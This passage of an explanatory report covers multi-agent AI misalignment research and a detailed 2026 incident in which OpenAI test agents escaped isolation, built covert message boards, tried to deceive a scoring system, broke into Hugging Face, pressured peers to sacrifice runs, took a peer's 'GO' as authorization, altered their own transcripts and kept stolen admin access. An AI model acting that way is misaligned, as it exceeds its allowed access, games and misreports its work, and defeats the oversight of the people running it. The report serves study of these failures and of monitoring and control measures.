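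The teams achieved more of the business goals but followed the rules less well. Reading the transcripts, the researchers found that agents with a narrow part of the job overlooked the ethical limits on the whole job, and that agents that behaved well didn't correct the others. The gap remained when the researchers left out cases where an agent refused the task, and also when people rated a sample without knowing which kind of system had produced it.

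*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examines how agents influence each other's opinions. It describes their choices with a model that physicists use for magnets. In its usual form, the chance that an agent chooses opinion A is

½ × [1 + tanh(βm + h)]

where m is the share of agents who hold A minus the share who hold the opposite, β is the pull of the majority and h is the agent's own leaning.

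If β is 1.5 and h is −0.1, each agent leans slightly against A and chooses it 45% of the time when opinion is evenly split. But if 90% of the group already hold A, m is 0.8 and each agent chooses A 90% of the time. The group therefore stays at 90% even though every member leans the other way, which testing agents one at a time would not reveal.

The study tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly while the agents' own leanings weakened, so large groups are probably at least as likely to get stuck. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that in a simple coordination game, interaction could strengthen a model's bias, override it or create a new one. The effect of group size also varied between models and was not linear, so a test with ten agents may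 not predict how a hundred will behave.

### One model's flaw, many times over

The agents in a group are often copies of one model. A sceptic could argue that when such a group behaves badly, the copies are just repeating the same flaw, and that fixing the model would fix the group.

Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of agents could share resources over several generations. Groups running on Claude cooperated 80 to 90% of the time, while groups running on Gemini often fell below 60%. All the groups had the same rules, so the difference came from the model. *Human Values Matter* (2026) describes how changing individual agents' values affected whole communities. Agents given a stronger emphasis on benevolence shared more and came to trust each other.

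Shen and colleagues' findings also fit the sceptical view quite well. Failing to follow ethical rules when given a narrow task and failing to object when another agent breaks them are both flaws in the individual agent. In principle, a developer could train both away. Even the price-matching rule would fail a stricter test. Against a rival that always charges $1.92, a competitive shop would earn most by charging about $1.66, but the agent stays at $1.92.

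The best reply depends on what "aligned" means. Hammond and colleagues use the word for an agent that does what its owner wants. The owners in Fish and colleagues' study wanted long-run profit, and their agents mostly earned more of it than they would have under competition. By that definition, aligning the agents better could make customers worse off. If "aligned" instead means good for everyone affected, the agents were misaligned. But an agent aligned in that sense has to weigh its owner's interests against those of strangers, and few shops would pay for one.

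An agent may also lack the information it would need to behave well. If someone splits a harmful job into harmless-looking parts, as Jones and colleagues did, even a well-meaning agent may have no way to recognise the harmful job. In the driving experiment, each model followed a good rule, but the two rules were incompatible.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concedes that no study of groups has established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. It answers that a developer who releases an agent because it is aligned needs it to stay aligned when it interacts with other agents. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't settle whether a failure comes from the individual agents or from their interaction. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) takes a position in between, arguing that known flaws of single models, such as a tendency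 to defer to confident partners, can get worse when similar agents interact.

Better experiments could distinguish between the two views. The simplest would compare a group of agents working together with the same number working separately. If one agent breaks a rule in 2% of attempts, at least one of ten independent copies will break it 18% of the time. A group's behavior would need a special explanation only if it broke the rule much more often than that, such as in 60% of attempts.

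Researchers could keep the model the same and change only which agents communicate with each other. If the harm changes a lot, the arrangement matters. They could also train away a specific flaw, confirm that single agents no longer show it even when given the messages a group member would receive, and then regroup the agents. If the harm disappears, the sceptics are right about that case.

The evidence suggests that both views are partly right. Better models would probably fix many of the problems Shen and colleagues found, but they wouldn't necessarily bring down high prices, which benefit the owners.

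### Testing, identifying and holding someone liable

The report's most convincing proposal is to test agents in groups. In the two-shop example, running the agent against a copy of itself would have revealed the problem in the first few rounds. This test takes few resources, and any company could run it before release.

Testing every combination would be impractical. With ten models, there are 220 possible teams of three and 2,002 teams of five if a team can include the same model more than once, even before the testers vary who can message whom. Rival companies would also have to give each other access to unreleased agents, which they may refuse to do for commercial reasons. Hammond and colleagues suggest that government safety institutes could help arrange such tests.

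The report also proposes giving every agent a unique identifier, so that people and other agents can look up its record. If a harmful instruction spread through a network, investigators could trace it and cut off the infected agents. But identifiers wouldn't lower the prices in the two shops, since everyone already knows which agent works for which shop. A public record of what agents do could reveal a lot about their owners, so the report calls for monitoring methods that protect privacy.

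Liability is harder because the law often holds people responsible only if they failed to take reasonable care, and courts have had few chances to decide what that means for an AI agent. If several agents cause harm together, joint and several liability could help. This rule lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who then divide the cost among themselves, but it applies only if the law already holds someone responsible.

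A shop owner might not know that a pricing agent was keeping prices high. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it wouldn't. In 2026 Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Testing agents in groups could make the duty of care more definite, because a company that never tested its pricing agent against a copy of that agent would find it harder to claim it had been careful.

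The report also recommends using a wider variety of models to reduce shared failures. But in the driving experiment, the cars got in each other's way because their models had learned different rules, which suggests that variety has a drawback. Variety is safer if the agents first agree on common rules for the situations where they meet.

For fast-moving failures, Hammond and colleagues point to the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices move too sharply. These can work before anyone knows which agent is at fault. Two shops that quietly keep their prices at $1.92 wouldn't trigger them, because those prices don't move.

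Operators could assign another AI system to watch the agents, but that system may be open to manipulation. Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to trick AI systems, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. The model tried to trick the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another model, and never when told that it was a person.

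## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. No person had told them to do this, so it counts as collusion.

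*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared on the same day, 26 August, together with a longer technical report. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and statements about what they believed or wanted are based mainly on that written reasoning.

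### How the message board began

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. Each agent got a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it launched tens of thousands of agents at once. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

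Many of the tasks had no proper solution. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

The agents worked on separate virtual computers, but they could all fetch software from the same internal store, and they discovered that they could leave notes for each other there. They were doing this before the July tests. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking for a file it couldn't find. Other agents found such notes the next day and soon left their own. In early July, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, which erased the notes.

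Testing resumed on 7 July. By 17:00 UTC the next day, some agents had set up a new message board. At about 23:00, an agent that didn't know about this board started another, which became the main one. This agent, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had concluded that the task was impossible and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

OpenAI unintentionally ran the termite test, which involves disturbing a group to see whether it recovers. The company destroyed the board, and within about two days agents had built another by a different method. However, these agents were not a lasting group repairing what it had lost. OpenAI points out that the research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, so its copies may have learned to look for such channels. The rebuilding therefore shows a strong tendency in the model, but it is weaker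 evidence that the group had a goal of its own.

### How the agents came to share a purpose

At first, agents with different tasks had little reason to help each other. Within hours, they had worked out how to obtain the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that the scoring system would check how they got each flag. An agent that had already seen its flag considered itself "poisoned", because a record of this would disqualify it. Hundreds of agents with unrelated tasks now believed they faced the same obstacle.

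The agents escaped their isolation and tried several ways to deceive the scoring system. Most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July was part of this effort, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were looking there for records of other test runs, which might contain clues about the scoring.

In fact, OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so any agent that had worked out its flag could have submitted it and passed. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, and the whole project depended on a false belief. That belief spread without an appointed coordinator because each new agent read about the supposed check on the board, and no agent there knew that it didn't exist.

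Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and had a language model sort their stated reasons for joining. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
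| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents seemed mainly interested in the scoring system, and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators conclude that the agents primarily wanted to understand how the scoring worked. Earlier reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had said that the goal was to steal answers, and OpenAI's August post still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver. Both reasons come from the test, and they are hard to separate because 97 agents gave one and 89 gave the other. The investigators also had no time to check the sorting closely.

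### Who led

On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the main board began, a new agent announced that it had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent decided to delegate, and over the following days it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

Nobody had appointed it, and it gave out only some of the assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of them on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July. But the agents it chose often passed on parts of their work, and of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

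Other leaders emerged during the attack. An agent called JAN183411 was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. It and an agent called LILY became two of the main coordinators, assigning other agents to particular parts of the attack. Agents seem to have gained influence by having a useful result or plenty of budget left. Early on 12 July, the eleven most important coordinators stopped running, along with many other agents. Activity fell sharply, but by 13 July another agent was giving orders to those that remained. The agents had no designed procedure for replacing lost leaders, unlike Zhu and colleagues' robot swarm.

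The agents also made rules for working together. They marked a message HOLD to ask others to wait, and VETO to object to a plan. In one case, a file that several agents needed had disappeared and the agent responsible for it didn't answer. A teammate looked up how others had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The agent responsible for the file later thanked the teammate. But another agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Agents also overwrote each other's work, and some ignored requests to pause.

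Some of these inventions spread only after an earlier attempt failed. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later a different agent, apparently independently, created its own because the list of messages had grown too long to read comfortably. That mailbox got replies, and other agents copied it.

On 13 July an agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages with private keys, a method that could also protect a robot vacuum from forged commands. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show which agent had sent an order, but none of the agents had the right to authorise an attack on another company.

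### How agents joined

Agent 38148c found working Hugging Face logins that people had left exposed online. Early on 11 July, it also extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated the break-in and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to take part. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined, though some only briefly.

Only a quarter of the 100 agents in the table mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The others apparently weren't recruited, but read about a success and looked for a way to contribute. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack.

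Many of the agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it". OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A peer then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as an "authorization" and went ahead, although its peer had no authority to give permission.

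A new employee on a busy team may make a similar mistake but can usually find out who the manager is, whereas these agents saw only the board. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which could explain why these agents followed requests from strangers so readily. The investigation didn't cover the training, so this remains a plausible guess.

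### Why some gave up their own runs

Some of the agents' experiments were likely to end an agent's run or destroy its chance of passing. For example, an agent might disable the program it was supposed to break into, to see whether a changed version would replace it. If the experiment failed, the agent couldn't get the original back.

The founder's successor assigned some long-running agents to recruit volunteers. The recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer promised to do an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent reminded it that it was poisoned and so had nothing to lose, and that the result could help hundreds. The volunteer wrote in its reasoning that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but it seems to have gone ahead. Another agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left,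 but gave in after deciding that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero".

As an invented example, suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. If it runs the experiment and gives up its own chance of passing, it loses 0.02 expected passes and the others gain three in total. The sacrifice makes sense if the agent values the others' passes as much as its own, which its task did not require.

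OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. The same habit could explain why agents helped strangers with unrelated tasks. Wijk and colleagues found a few cases of agents trading favours, but most agents shared their discoveries without asking for anything in return. They noticed no agents free-riding on others' work.

The agents' willingness to help each other had limits. One agent devised a way for others to report what happened at the moment of scoring, after their own runs had ended, which could help only agents that were still running. Several agents tried it, but the inventor removed its version minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its own task too high. In another experiment, an agent tried to restart its virtual computer and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, the others had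 concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everybody not to try it.

### The agents that refused

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that noticed another agent was probably behind the attack and decided not to take part. The investigators paraphrase its conclusion as "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." OpenAI quotes two agents that reached the same conclusion. One called the break-in "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't," while the other recognised it as hacking and reasoned, "We should not."

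Partial refusals were more common. One agent realised that it could shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but kept using the access it had gained. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. A third agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). Judging by its name, this was 38148c, the same agent that had found the logins and first extracted data from Hugging Face.

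The agents that refused didn't alert any humans. The investigators searched their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a person and found between three and six, none of which did. One thought it wasn't its task to report exposed logins, and another noted that there was no user to notify. Some raised the alarm on the message board, but only other agents read it.

An easy way to contact a person might have changed the outcome. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the attack, at least one would almost certainly have reported it. Copies of one model don't decide independently, so the real chance of a report would be lower. Developers could easily test this by giving agents a button for reporting other agents and counting how often they use it.

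### How people noticed

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks before. The dates come from OpenAI's two accounts and from Wijk and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the first message board and getting internet access without permission |
| 27 June | Security staff trace an alert to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but the staff on call advise that the test needn't stop |
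| 4–6 July | The software store crashes, and OpenAI discovers that someone has gained administrator control of it, blocks the known routes and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 12 July, about 01:30 UTC | Many agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
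| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The remote helpers in San Francisco had too many questions to answer. Some OpenAI employees already knew about the message board, but the leaders responsible for the early July response didn't grasp its importance. Because of the on-call staff's advice on 27 June, the agents kept running for another week, until the store crashed.

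Hugging Face's defenders stopped the attack, but they had some luck because most of the agents had already shut down the day before. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the runs, because so many stopped at once and the agents hadn't mentioned nearing the end of their budgets. Nobody seems to have ended the runs because of the attack, which OpenAI connected with its agents only eight days later.

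People couldn't have kept up with the board by reading it. At ten seconds for each of the 70,000 messages and files, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Software has to do most of this reading. OpenAI already had programs that monitor its models' written reasoning, but it hadn't run them on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the incident is a favourable case for the monitor, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the attack to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

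According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, along with some internal data. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 logged events and found no sign that anyone had changed the public models or datasets.

### What the investigation could and couldn't establish

The two August accounts agree on the main dates but differ in some details. Wijk and colleagues write that 38148c found two working logins and that the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 on 11 July. OpenAI counts 14 working logins in total and quotes an agent that gives the time as 17:24. The investigators had to reconstruct most times from clues in the transcripts, so a difference of about an hour isn't surprising. The accounts aren't fully independent, as OpenAI drew partly on the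 investigators' work.

The main board contained about 1.2 million entries, far more than the number of messages, because agents had split their files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After putting the pieces back together, Wijk and colleagues identified around 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and they estimate they missed a few thousand more.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their remit ended on 13 July, so it excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning to be quoted word for word.

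METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. The investigators admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators' records were nearly complete. For 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages, they found the exact action that had produced the message, and for six more they found the probable author. But in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had altered the record of what they did. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could have missed more skilful alterations.

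The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One of those agents had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they can't rule it out.

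This problem is most likely to affect the findings about motive, which depend on a model's interpretation of other agents' reasoning. The message counts are more reliable because most of them came from simple text searches. Having another company's model analyse a sample of the same transcripts would be a useful check.

More time and data also changed the findings. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. They learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully altered records. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, in which the investigators would have missed this.

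### A warning shot or too much zeal

Cotra, giving her personal opinion, calls the incident a major warning shot. In the known cases of cheating from six months earlier, a single agent might change a test or look at an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that continued after many of their runs had ended. She expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company, and thinks such an operation could eventually grow into a takeover. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot" but makes no such forecast.

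Others think the agents pursued an assigned task much too hard. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI "was just completing a task" and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, was talking about OpenAI rather than the agents when he said he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Both men spoke before Wijk and colleagues published their findings.

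A lot of evidence supports this reading. Almost all the agents in the table wanted information about the scoring, and the founder's successor seemed to lose interest in the attack when nobody found a connection between Hugging Face and the test programs. The agents often tried to get past automatic security checks, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. OpenAI had given them unsolvable tasks, huge budgets and no good way to stop.

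However, an agent that cared only about its own task wouldn't have given up its run to help others. Many volunteers thought they had little left to lose, which makes their choice less remarkable, but they could have stopped instead of helping. Some agents also collected logins and access that had no clear connection with their tasks. One noted in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from the original task into work for the swarm. Too much zeal explains why the agents wanted to beat the scoring system, but not why they treated the group's progress as a goal and the group's approval as permission.

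Almost all the agents were copies of one model, so training that model better might have prevented the attack. But the agents shared a message board, so one could wreck its own run in an experiment and the others could still use the result, which a single agent couldn't have done alone.

OpenAI reports that, in a test it developed after the incident, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This makes the incident look less alarming for ordinary users, but the number of agents also matters. If 5% of 20,000 agents would try to break into something, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten, and in July one agent's request for help was enough to start the main board.

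Cotra's comparison with earlier cheating fits the evidence well. Her forecast is less certain, because agents that rarely thought about hiding from people are some way from running a secret operation. But one event after the attack supports her concern. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of OpenAI's software store. The access outlasted the agents that first obtained it, though nobody seems to have planned that.

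### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now isolates its tests more strictly and limits internet access more tightly. It also requires developers to monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing with tools. It also paused part of the training of its latest models, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

If the monitoring raises a very serious alert, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Agents could post about 200 messages in that time, at the rate of the main board's first three hours. The limit would still have been fast enough in July, when about 11 hours passed between the first extraction of data from Hugging Face and the first commands on its servers. On 27 June, staff found the message board but let a test continue. Under the new rule,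 a real alert of this kind would have required them to pause it.

The company is also changing how it trains its models. It wants to reward agents for recognising that a task is broken, and for asking for help or stopping safely. Other training is supposed to teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. This would directly address the mistake of the agent that took the GO message for permission.

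Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. When OpenAI came forward, The Record said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. An official investigation could look at what Wijk and colleagues had to leave out, including OpenAI's decisions in May and June.

METR wants AI companies to keep records of all such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. By May 2026 it had documented 44 cases in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, The Decoder reports. METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, to try to reproduce the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked its own researchers from using it too.
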